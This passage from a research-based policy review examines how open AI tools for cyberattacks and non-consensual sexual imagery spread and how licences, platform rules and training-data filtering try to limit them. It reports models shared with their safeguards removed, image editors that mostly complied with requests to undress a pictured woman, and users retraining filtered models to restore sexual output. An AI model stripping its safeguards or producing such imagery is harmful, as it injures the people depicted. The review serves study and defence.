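If the total of 831 had been doubling every two weeks and had continued to do so, it would have reached about 13,300 eight weeks later. The actual total was 8,427, so the withdrawal would have kept nearly 4,900 consoles from appearing. If the total had been doubling every four weeks, it would have reached only about 3,300, which would mean that growth accelerated after the withdrawal. A doubling time of about 2.4 weeks would have produced the actual total, which would mean no net change in growth. Determining which of these happened would require weekly figures from August and September.

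Those weekly figures would have to come from a scan that was already looking for ARTEX. Researchers often start searching for a tool after somebody reports attacks with it, and the first prominent report of attacks with ARTEX came one day before its withdrawal. Consoles that had disappeared by then would be easy to miss, so the count for the earlier period would be too low. A running total of addresses also overstates later growth, because an operator who moves to a new address counts twice.

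A second estimate suggests much slower growth. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, dated 24 November, that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet, "such as 'ARTEX' or 'CyberStrikeAI'", had almost doubled since October. The other count grew tenfold in roughly the same period. Both figures could be right, because the Swiss one combines several tools and covers only reachable agents, whereas a running total still includes addresses that have gone offline. But they give very different impressions of the weeks after the withdrawal.

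The other complication is that publicity grew throughout the period. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) covered the FBI's alert for a specialist audience on the day it came out. Four days later, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) explained the tool to Newsweek readers, while Americans were worried about a series of unrelated outages. By 1 December, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had issued their own guidance, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

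This attention could have raised or lowered the numbers. Would-be attackers learned from it that ARTEX existed and worked, and Cox's articles made it widely known that people were still giving it away on GitHub. Security teams may have installed copies to study them, which would add consoles without adding attackers. Organisations that heeded the warnings became harder to break into, so attacks could have succeeded less often even as installations increased.

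Some of the face-swapping developers had predicted that deleting a project would draw attention to it. ARTEX isn't a good test of that prediction, because most of the coverage was about the attacks, and the FBI would presumably have issued a warning even if the repository had still been online. The withdrawal made a good headline about copies that nobody could take back, but it was a small part of the news.

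A fairer test would compare ARTEX with a similar tool that its owner left online, using the same scan for both and starting before the withdrawal. If ARTEX then grew more slowly, the withdrawal would be a likely reason. CyberStrikeAI was almost suitable because it stayed on GitHub for seven weeks after ARTEX had gone. But some people ran both programs, and others may have switched from ARTEX to CyberStrikeAI when Autumn-27 closed the project. Switching would make the withdrawal look effective even if the number of attacks stayed the same, so the test would also have to count total attacks across all such tools.

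## Studies of licences that forbid harmful uses

Autumn-27 could take ARTEX off GitHub but could not cancel the permission to share it that the open-source licence had already given everyone with a copy. A behavioural-use licence is meant to deal with abuse before release, by letting people copy and change a work only if they avoid a list of forbidden uses. A developer can add such a list without writing code, and it can cover uses that a filter can't easily recognise, such as fraud or harassment.

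### Earlier licences and the AI proposal

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) cites an early example, the licence for the data-exchange format JSON, which includes the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The paper points out that most people can convince themselves they aren't doing evil. Ehmke's Hippocratic License, published in 2019, set a more definite standard by referring to human rights.

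Contractor and colleagues proposed similar licences for AI, now known as Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). They argued that nobody outside a company enforced its ethical guidelines and that legislation was slow, while developers already knew how to use licences. To show that the idea was practical, they turned principles from the Montreal Declaration, a statement on responsible AI, into sample clauses. One forbids imitating or altering a person's likeness or voice to damage their reputation.

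The proposal was also meant to encourage openness. Without such a licence, a worried developer often has to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also defends the licences as an alternative to closing access.

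### How CreativeML OpenRAIL-M works

The licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 is a prominent example. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, its drafters adapted it from the licence of BLOOM, an open language model. "Open" in the name means that people may use and redistribute the model freely as long as they keep the restrictions. The text, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is meant to work in four steps:

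1. Everyone who contributed to the model gives each user free, permanent permission to copy, change and distribute it, subject to the licence's terms.
2. The user agrees not to use the model, or any modified version, for eleven listed purposes. These include breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and spreading false information in order to harm someone.
3. Anyone who passes the model on, or lets others use it through a website, must put the same restrictions into their own agreement with those users.
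4. A user who breaks the terms loses the permission that depended on them, and the licensor can in principle sue over further copying.

The licence never spells out the fourth step. It expressly ends someone's rights only if they bring a patent lawsuit over the model, and then it ends only their patent rights. The earlier sample licence by Contractor and colleagues goes much further, letting the developer end the agreement, demand the return or destruction of every copy, and publicise the violation for a year.

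Under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, and users are expected to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms suit a model that runs on the licensor's servers, but they do little to stop someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer.

The list doesn't mention sexual deepfakes. Its bans on harassment and harmful falsehoods would cover most cases in which someone publishes one. A user who makes one but shows it to nobody could argue that neither ban applies, much as one member of the face-swapping project thought private pornography was acceptable. Whether the licence forbade the image would then depend on whether making it was illegal, since the licence also bans unlawful uses. McDuff and colleagues compared seven other licences and found a clearer rule, which bans altering a real person's appearance or voice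 without informed consent.

The duty to pass on the restrictions has influenced later licences. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* lists prohibited uses to be compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence. Its publishers warn that, because of this list, it is not a free software licence, and they recommend it only for models derived from Stable Diffusion.

### Why open-source licences can't include the list

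The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for approving licences, forbids discrimination against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". A licence that excludes pornographers or arms manufacturers does not meet this standard. The organisation's Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, likewise requires that people can use an AI system for any purpose.

Some maintainers cannot switch to a behavioural-use licence because of the licence the first author chose. Contractor and colleagues explain that version 3 of the GPL does not let developers add restrictions on use to code they received under it. The more flexible Apache 2.0 licence lets developers release modified versions under new terms.

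Like the GPL, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. A developer who regrets publishing a model under it may have a claim against users who break its terms, but can't withdraw permission from everyone else.

### Detecting a breach

Suppose someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on photographs of a former colleague, then uses an anonymous account to post sexual images of the colleague. To enforce the licence, the developers would have to learn of the images, show that they came from this model and find out who made them.

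Contractor and colleagues suggest that licences could require audits or regular reports of use. A company might agree to this, but a stranger who downloads a free file is unlikely to send reports. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Automated scanners can find code that uses a restricted model, but they are poor at showing what the model is being used for.

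The researchers suggest fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output, which could help trace an image to a model. They also recommend public channels for reporting violations. None of these measures would identify the person behind the account, although a victim's report might give the developers a reason to investigate.

### Who could sue, and for what

The licence is an agreement between the licensor and the user, so the person in the images isn't a party to it and would probably need another legal basis for a claim. Developers have the right to enforce the licence, but they may be volunteers with no money for a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues propose that developers publish lists of violations and seek free legal help to bring cases together.

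A developer who did sue could claim copyright infringement, breach of contract or both, and ask for money or a court order to stop the use. The copyright claim has a precedent in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which an American appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence could be enforceable conditions of copyright. But that case was about code written by people. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because an automated training process sets the numbers and they are purely functional.

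If Henderson and Lemley are right, Stable Diffusion's developers restricted the part of the release with the weaker copyright. Their licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, forbids certain uses of the model but exempts the accompanying code. Restricting the code as well might not have helped much, since Henderson and Lemley note that anyone with the weights can usually rewrite the software that runs them.

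A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the same way, but it applies only to people who agreed to the terms, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have seen them. American courts also disagree about when federal copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful use are less likely to be overridden than bans on building competing models, because a rule against impersonation, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying.

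Even a successful case might do little for the victim. The developer would have trouble quantifying its own loss when a stranger harassed somebody else, and an order to stop using the model would not remove images that had already spread.

### No known lawsuit against an abuser

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no licensor that had sued someone for breaking a harmful-use clause in an AI model's licence, despite clear evidence of misuse. No such case appears to have followed by December 2026. They considered Stable Diffusion an ideal test, because its terms prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery and many people had used it to make such images.

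In the nearest example in their account, Meta sent takedown requests in 2023 to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama language model. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests. Meta was trying to control who had the model, which is easier to detect than how people use it.

Investigators can find some abusers, at least those who run a public business, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images, relying on a law against unfair business practices rather than a licence. Cost isn't a full explanation either, since several of the companies that publish these licences can afford lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suspect that licensors also doubt they would win.

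Lawsuits are an incomplete measure of enforcement, because a licensor may send a warning letter and the recipient may comply without leaving any public record. This is more likely with an identifiable company than with an anonymous harasser.

### Adoption on Hugging Face

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted the licences of 174,163 models on Hugging Face. RAIL licences were the second most common type, after Apache, and their share had grown from 1% to 24% in 16 months. Two counts from 2025 found more models with behavioural-use terms, but these made up a smaller share of all models counted.

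| Date of count | Source | Models with behavioural-use terms | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| Spring 2025 | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

The other 2025 count, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), puts 114,797 models, or 19.0%, in a category for licences written specifically for machine learning. The gap between 12.1% and 19.0% probably reflects different definitions more than a change in developers' behaviour. Definitions also complicate comparisons with 2024, when the researchers counted 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately, although that licence also restricts harmful uses.

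Anyone who modified Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, and image generators made up the largest group of models with these licences. The fast growth before 2024 therefore doesn't mean that 41,700 developers independently decided to forbid abuse. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

Two smaller samples provide better evidence of deliberate choice. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four experienced developers who had released projects under licences that forbid harmful uses. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and one said that writing a licence was "not our expertise". The researchers later put a licence generator online, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months, choosing more restrictions for models than for source code.

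The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioural restrictions, but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open one and back. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about behavioural restrictions partly because no court has tested them.

### How often the restrictions disappear

Jewitt and colleagues tested whether software developers kept the licence restrictions of the models they used. They selected 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. They analysed the code to check that each program ran the model. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 repositories, whose licence files they scanned automatically.

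Licences conflicted in 35.5% of the links between a model and a program where both licences were known (128,568 of 362,424). In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the program had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a program with a licence of the same kind, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences such as the GPL, which developers have known for decades.

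The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the duty to pass on restrictions. They assumed that a program must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. When they instead applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which has no rules for AI licences, only 3.2% of the links were in conflict. The Commission's table misses real breaches, but the researchers' rule may count some lawful arrangements as conflicts, such as a program that has an MIT licence for its own code and downloads Stable Diffusion separately under the model's own terms.

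The 0.4% figure is therefore better evidence of whether users are told about restrictions than of whether anyone broke the law. Someone who reads only the program's licence will usually see no list of forbidden uses and may assume there isn't one. The study compared licences and did not examine how people used the programs, so it can't show whether missing restrictions led to more abuse.

Modified models are a clearer test, because CreativeML OpenRAIL-M explicitly requires them to keep its restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, traced how licences changed when one developer built on another's model. Developers tended to switch from commercial and restrictive licences, including those of Llama, Google's Gemma and the OpenRAIL family, to permissive and copyleft ones. The study attributes this to pressures towards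 openness that outweigh the fear of legal action. Another possible explanation is that many developers chose a familiar licence without reading the original.

Jewitt and colleagues also suspect that convenience and limited knowledge are among the causes. They calculated that developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs by choosing a different licence. Better software could therefore restore many of the missing notices, but it would do little to stop people from removing them on purpose.

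### Companies, platforms and legitimate users

The best argument for these licences is that companies will obey use restrictions without being sued. Contractor and colleagues expect this because company lawyers check the licences of the software their firms use and want to avoid expensive disputes. This is plausible for a firm that is considering a face-swapping product and has money to lose. The drift studies suggest that many developers don't check licences carefully, but the studies don't separate large companies from hobbyists, so they can't show how well the restrictions deter companies.

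The licences may also help establish norms. McDuff and colleagues found that almost all the licences they compared banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. A developer who is unsure what others consider unacceptable can learn it from these prohibitions. They could influence someone facing an ambiguous request, but a person who has already decided to harass a former partner is unlikely to read them.

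Critics object that the terms are vague. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which could cover satire of a politician as well as abuse of a private person. It also forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, and a cautious researcher might wonder whether that includes sample fakes made to train police. This vagueness mostly burdens people who take licences seriously, since the wording doesn't affect those who ignore the terms.

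Legitimate users face practical problems too. They may be unable to combine a restricted work with GPL code, and companies have to pay lawyers to review unfamiliar terms. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that people who reject the conditions lose access to the work. Henderson and Lemley add that broad restrictions can discourage good-faith research. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses with some room for customisation, which would reduce the confusion but would not solve the problem of enforcement.

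An unenforced licence can also give lawmakers false confidence. In written testimony to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) described Stable Diffusion, which it helped to develop, as subject to "our ethical use license". Meta cited Llama 2's list of prohibited uses when a US agency asked about the risks of open models. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers not to rely on such terms until a court has tested them, and to ban harmful uses by law instead. Contractor and colleagues warned in their original proposal that unenforced licences could add to "ethics washing", or the mere appearance of ethical behaviour.

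Licences may be more useful to hosting platforms, which can remove a file without going to court. Hugging Face, for example, removed a copy of InsightFace's model on licensing grounds. A harmful-use clause could similarly justify removing a modified version of Stable Diffusion whose description advertises sexual images of a named person. The evidence would be on the platform's own page, so nobody would need to investigate how people use the model in private.

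## Measurements of what hosting platforms carry and remove

Removing a file from a hosting platform can affect many people, because most users look for models in only a few places. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups connected with AI video. They concluded that the models people adapt for sexual videos spread largely through a few platforms, above all Civitai. Hugging Face is far larger, with more than 2.9 million models of all kinds by July 2026.

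### GPT-4chan and the problem of judging a model

In the summer of 2022, the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech. A chatbot running the model then posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

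*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face responded to Kilcher's experiment. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment after three days but was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. This would have let researchers keep downloading the model while removing the easiest way for casual visitors to use it. The staff eventually blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the company had no content policy for such a case.

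Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than ordinary posts because they are both content and tools. A model can reproduce material from its training data, so a platform may be storing something illegal without knowing it. Other people can also use the model for purposes its uploader never considered. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but a model's page shows only a name, a description and perhaps some sample images. Banning every model capable of abuse would remove most general-purpose image generators, but uploaders could evade a ban on models advertised for abuse by not mentioning that use.

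### What the platforms forbid

GitHub's rule on deepfake tools covers projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" making non-consensual intimate imagery. According to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, staff consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and the support its maintainers give. GitHub can therefore reach different decisions about two repositories with almost identical code. A project whose maintainer refuses to help people make pornography has a better case for staying online than one whose maintainer sends them to a pornography site for advice.

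GitHub sometimes wants a project changed rather than removed. In its public discussion of the rule, GitHub staff told the maintainer with the forum links that they hoped the project would stay public "with a few modifications". A separate GitHub policy, *Sexually Obscene Content*, forbids the intimate images themselves.

The campaign group NCOSE had pressed GitHub for such a rule. In a letter to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, NCOSE (2024) reported a 20% increase in repositories for "nudification", or turning a picture of a clothed person into a nude. GitHub's rule took effect that May, and NCOSE welcomed it in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. Nobody seems to have published a matching count from after May, which would help show whether the rule reduced the number of repositories.

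Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made "without explicit consent of the people represented" and any sexual content involving minors. The company announced an updated version of its rules in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), about a year after GPT-4chan's release. Users can flag a model, and the company considers where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

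After warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face has since changed its terms to require all account holders to take steps to prevent the misuse of their models for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. According to eSafety, Hugging Face must enforce these terms whenever it learns of a breach. A hobbyist who shares a model there has therefore agreed to reduce some of its risks, which an ordinary open-source licence would not require.

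Civitai's old rules banned images showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" but allowed models that could generate images of those people. Uploaders could stay within the rules by choosing innocent sample images. In May 2025, Civitai banned the models too.

| Platform | What it forbids | What may escape |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Projects designed for or promoting non-consensual intimate imagery | A capable tool with a bland description |
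| Hugging Face | Sexual content without the consent of the people shown, or involving minors | A general image editor that can undress anyone |
| Civitai, since May 2025 | Models made to recreate a real person | A general model for sexual content, used with somebody's photograph |

Rules about hacking models lead to the same difficulty. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. People may want such a model because the original refuses harmless requests, so the tag is weak evidence of bad intent.

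App stores also find open advertising easiest to police. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) explains that Apple and Google have begun to remove apps marketed for undressing people. The paper also audited face-swapping apps with more innocent uses, and most failed on safety. A developer can comply with a marketing rule by rewriting the advertisement.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

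The largest count of models for imitating real people is in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which covers every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the platform's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times, an average of about 430 times each.

Four-fifths of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image generator a new subject without retraining all of it. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The people described as celebrities were often not very famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags connecting the person with Instagram, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

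The tags don't reliably show how many models their creators intended for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags.

The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. Of these, 1,397 shared only one model each, while the other 1,407 uploaded about 96% of the models. One account uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat uploaders. A banned user can open another account, but losing hundreds of uploads and an established following is a larger setback than losing one file.

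To compare platforms, the researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding those with few downloads. They judged from the names and descriptions that about 2,080 were for imitating identifiable people, with 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face's rules prohibited content that showed people without their consent, while Civitai's rules had the gap for models. The rules may explain part of the difference, but Civitai also specialised in image generation and attracted more hobbyists. The researchers also searched the two sites slightly differently, counting only LoRAs on Civitai.

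New base models increased the supply. The number of new "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the researchers' sample depicted identifiable people. This fits the earlier prediction about scarce components, since one company's release gave thousands of hobbyists a better model to build on.

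The 14.9 million downloads are not a count of victims. A downloaded model may never be used, or it may produce thousands of images. Many of the images may not be sexual, and several models can depict the same actress. Hawkins and colleagues could not see what people generated and, for ethical reasons, did not run the models themselves.

Their count also leaves out models that people keep on their own computers or share in private channels, as six of the creators interviewed by Kang and colleagues did. A teenager who makes a model of a classmate has little reason to upload it to a public site. The study therefore measures the risk to actresses and influencers much better than the risk to people who are not well known.

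### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai's ban in May 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a leading host reverses its policy. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments for websites. A card processor also stopped serving Civitai that month. Kamachee and colleagues mention new regulations as a second cause, so the ban can't show what either pressure would have achieved alone.

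The payment companies had little power over the people making the models. Users could tip creators in Civitai's own currency, but all the "Celebrity" models together had earned tips worth only about $1,500, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The site itself needed customers who could pay by card, which gave the payment companies leverage they would not have over a volunteer maintainer who takes no money.

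The Oxford Internet Institute said in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, a note about the study, that the new policy would remove all 35,000 models the researchers had analysed. One company's decision could therefore remove models that thousands of separate uploaders had left online.

Users organised to save the models before they disappeared and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. If no other public copies had survived, the number of models on the two platforms would have fallen by roughly 85%.

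The real reduction was probably smaller. Kamachee and colleagues found a separate website that preserves material from Civitai. The people saving the models may also have started with the most popular ones. The top 100 models on Civitai were 0.3% of the total but accounted for almost 10% of the downloads, so 5,000 models chosen for their popularity could meet much more than 15% of the earlier demand.

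The change on Hugging Face was large and in the other direction. The Oxford researchers had found 197 such models there in December 2024, although their search was narrower. Kamachee and colleagues report that the reuploads broke the platform's rules, but some stayed online for nearly five months despite several removal requests. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. Hugging Face later removed some of them. Transformer's 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found many others.

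This is clear evidence that files moved, but it gives little indication of how many users moved with them. No published study appears to have followed Civitai's users after the ban. Researchers would need download figures for the same models from the months before and after the ban, on Hugging Face, the archive site and anywhere else the files went. Those figures would still miss people who already had the files and could keep using them without visiting any platform.

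Better measurements exist for pirated films and music. Kamachee and colleagues cite research from 2023 which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%. This supports the idea that restrictions at popular sites deter some users, who don't bother to look further, but it doesn't show how many they would deter in this case. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants to humiliate a former partner has no lawful substitute and may search harder.

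Closing a distribution site does not end the abuse either. MrDeepFakes, the pornography site that had replaced Reddit's forum, shut in 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* described undressing services that year as "entrenched as ever". These services existed before the site closed, so their survival isn't evidence that its users moved to them. It does show that Civitai's ban covers only one way of making the images, because the services need only one photograph of the victim and no special model.

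### The audit of Hugging Face's image editors

Hugging Face offers tools like this through Spaces, small apps that visitors can use in a browser. Many Spaces run on Hugging Face's own servers, so the company has much the same control over them as the developer of a closed model has over that model.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested how it used that control. They work with the non-profit AI Forensics. Their audit had three parts, each with a different sample.

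They first looked for safeguards in the apps' code. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model review the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit material, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Most of those that checked the output used the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

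A code review could miss a safeguard inside the AI model, so the researchers tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an artificial picture of a woman and plainly asked it to undress her. Seven of the nine complied, so hidden safeguards are unlikely to explain the 3% figure. The sample is small, but these Spaces were among the first tools a visitor would find.

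For the third part, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what people asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. They classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those (about 650 requests) as attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture. Almost all of these attempts targeted women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.

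Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of the requests, whereas celebrities dominated on Civitai. This suggests that counting models by name misses most of the people at risk from image editors. But some of the pictures may have shown artificial people, and the researchers couldn't tell how many.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content. That isn't certain, because they counted requests rather than people. Everyone received an error message, so a persistent user could have tried many wordings, while someone who wanted to remove a background may have given up after one attempt. A few unknown Spaces may also attract different visitors from the popular ones. The experiment does show that people looking for this kind of abuse quickly find ordinary image editors, even ones not advertised for it.

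According to an article in WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted and said it was working on it. The company also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan repeated both statements in a letter to Delangue, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on 30 July. She asked what the company had tried, which technical limits had stopped it and how many Spaces it had removed, with answers due by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two national authorities.

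Hugging Face's answer is partly convincing, because its 1.5 million Spaces contain code by many different developers and one filter may not fit all of them. But the platform could test the apps without reading every user's request. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the audit's project page, announced a prototype that does this by automatically testing Spaces and identifying those that can produce such images. Hugging Face could then ask the developer of each one to add a safeguard or lose the Space.

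A test like this would miss some apps and wrongly flag others, and a developer could change an app after it passed. A skilled user could also avoid the test by running a copy at home, but the people in the experiment chose a free app in a browser.

### Which video models people choose

Platforms carry what developers release, so developers' choices affect how much there is to remove. To study this for video, Kamachee and colleagues took the ten families of open video models with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted how often each name appeared in searches of Reddit, Civitai and the archive site, and counted sexual results separately.

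The table gives each family's share of the search results. For example, Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 24% of the non-sexual results on Reddit and 46% of the sexual ones.

| Model family | Reddit: non-sexual | Reddit: sexual | Models on Civitai and archive: non-sexual | Models on Civitai and archive: sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
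| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.7% |

Two model families made up more than 85% of the sexual results on Reddit, which gives a few developers considerable influence over what is easy to make. Kamachee and colleagues say that people use all four of the top families disproportionately for sexual content. That holds well for Wan, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, and for Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit. It is doubtful for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, which have a larger share of non-sexual content than of sexual content on some measures. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the others, so its share of sexual videos there reflects its overall popularity.

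These are also counts of search results, so they may include Reddit posts that complain about a model. The researchers use sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual content, which is much harder to identify. Someone who makes sexual videos of invented characters therefore counts the same as someone who makes them of a neighbour.

Licence terms do not distinguish the models people favour for sexual content from the ones they ignore. Five of the ten model families had licences that explicitly prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, and the most popular families for sexual content include one with this prohibition and one without it. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has the prohibition, while Wan's doesn't mention such imagery.

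The researchers searched each developer's technical report for stronger precautions, such as removing pornography from the training data or testing what the model could produce, and found very little. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering Wan's training data. Either the filter was weak or users restored the model's ability to produce pornography through further training. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

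Stable Diffusion's versions allow a better comparison because they came from the same company. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on loosely filtered images from the internet, then removed adult material from the data for version 2.0 in November 2022. On Civitai, three searches for sexual images returned at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions and 128 for the 2.x versions. The site listed 37,075 sexual models based on 1.x and 186 based on 2.x.

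Much of this difference reflects how few people used version 2 for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies about 76,000 non-sexual models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x. At the 1.x ratio, those 930 would have come with about 460 sexual models instead of 186. On this measure, the filter is associated with a reduction of around 60%, rather than the 99.5% calculated from the raw counts.

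The 60% figure may be too low, because the filter could also have made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" it because it couldn't produce sexual content. Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so it had also lost abilities unrelated to nudity. People who disliked version 2 could still go back to version 1. The filter therefore reduced abuse of version 2 without removing the tool that abusers already had. It might have achieved more in the first release, when no open model of similar quality existed.

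Stability AI released its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023, eight months after 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to training on adult material after the complaints, though the company did not address this in its technical report. SDXL's ratio of sexual to non-sexual models was 0.69, the highest of the three generations.

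## Experiments on whether safeguards last and whether friction deters

Comparing Stable Diffusion's versions can't isolate the effect of the training data, but researchers can do so by training otherwise identical models with and without certain material, then trying to teach the excluded material to the models that lack it. Such experiments test the claim, made by many of the face-swapping developers, that a safeguard in an open tool is pointless because someone can remove it. Testing the opposing claim, that small obstacles deter many casual abusers, requires experiments on people. The closest ones took place on websites, not in code repositories.

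### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects an open model for longer than suppressing that knowledge after training. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, they tested the models with less sensitive questions on related topics.

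The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model learned from the full collection of documents. For the others, a program searched the documents for terms linked to the unwanted topics. The strictest filter dropped every document it flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

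The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the selected biology, and on one type of question they did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not visibly decline. O'Brien and colleagues caution that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

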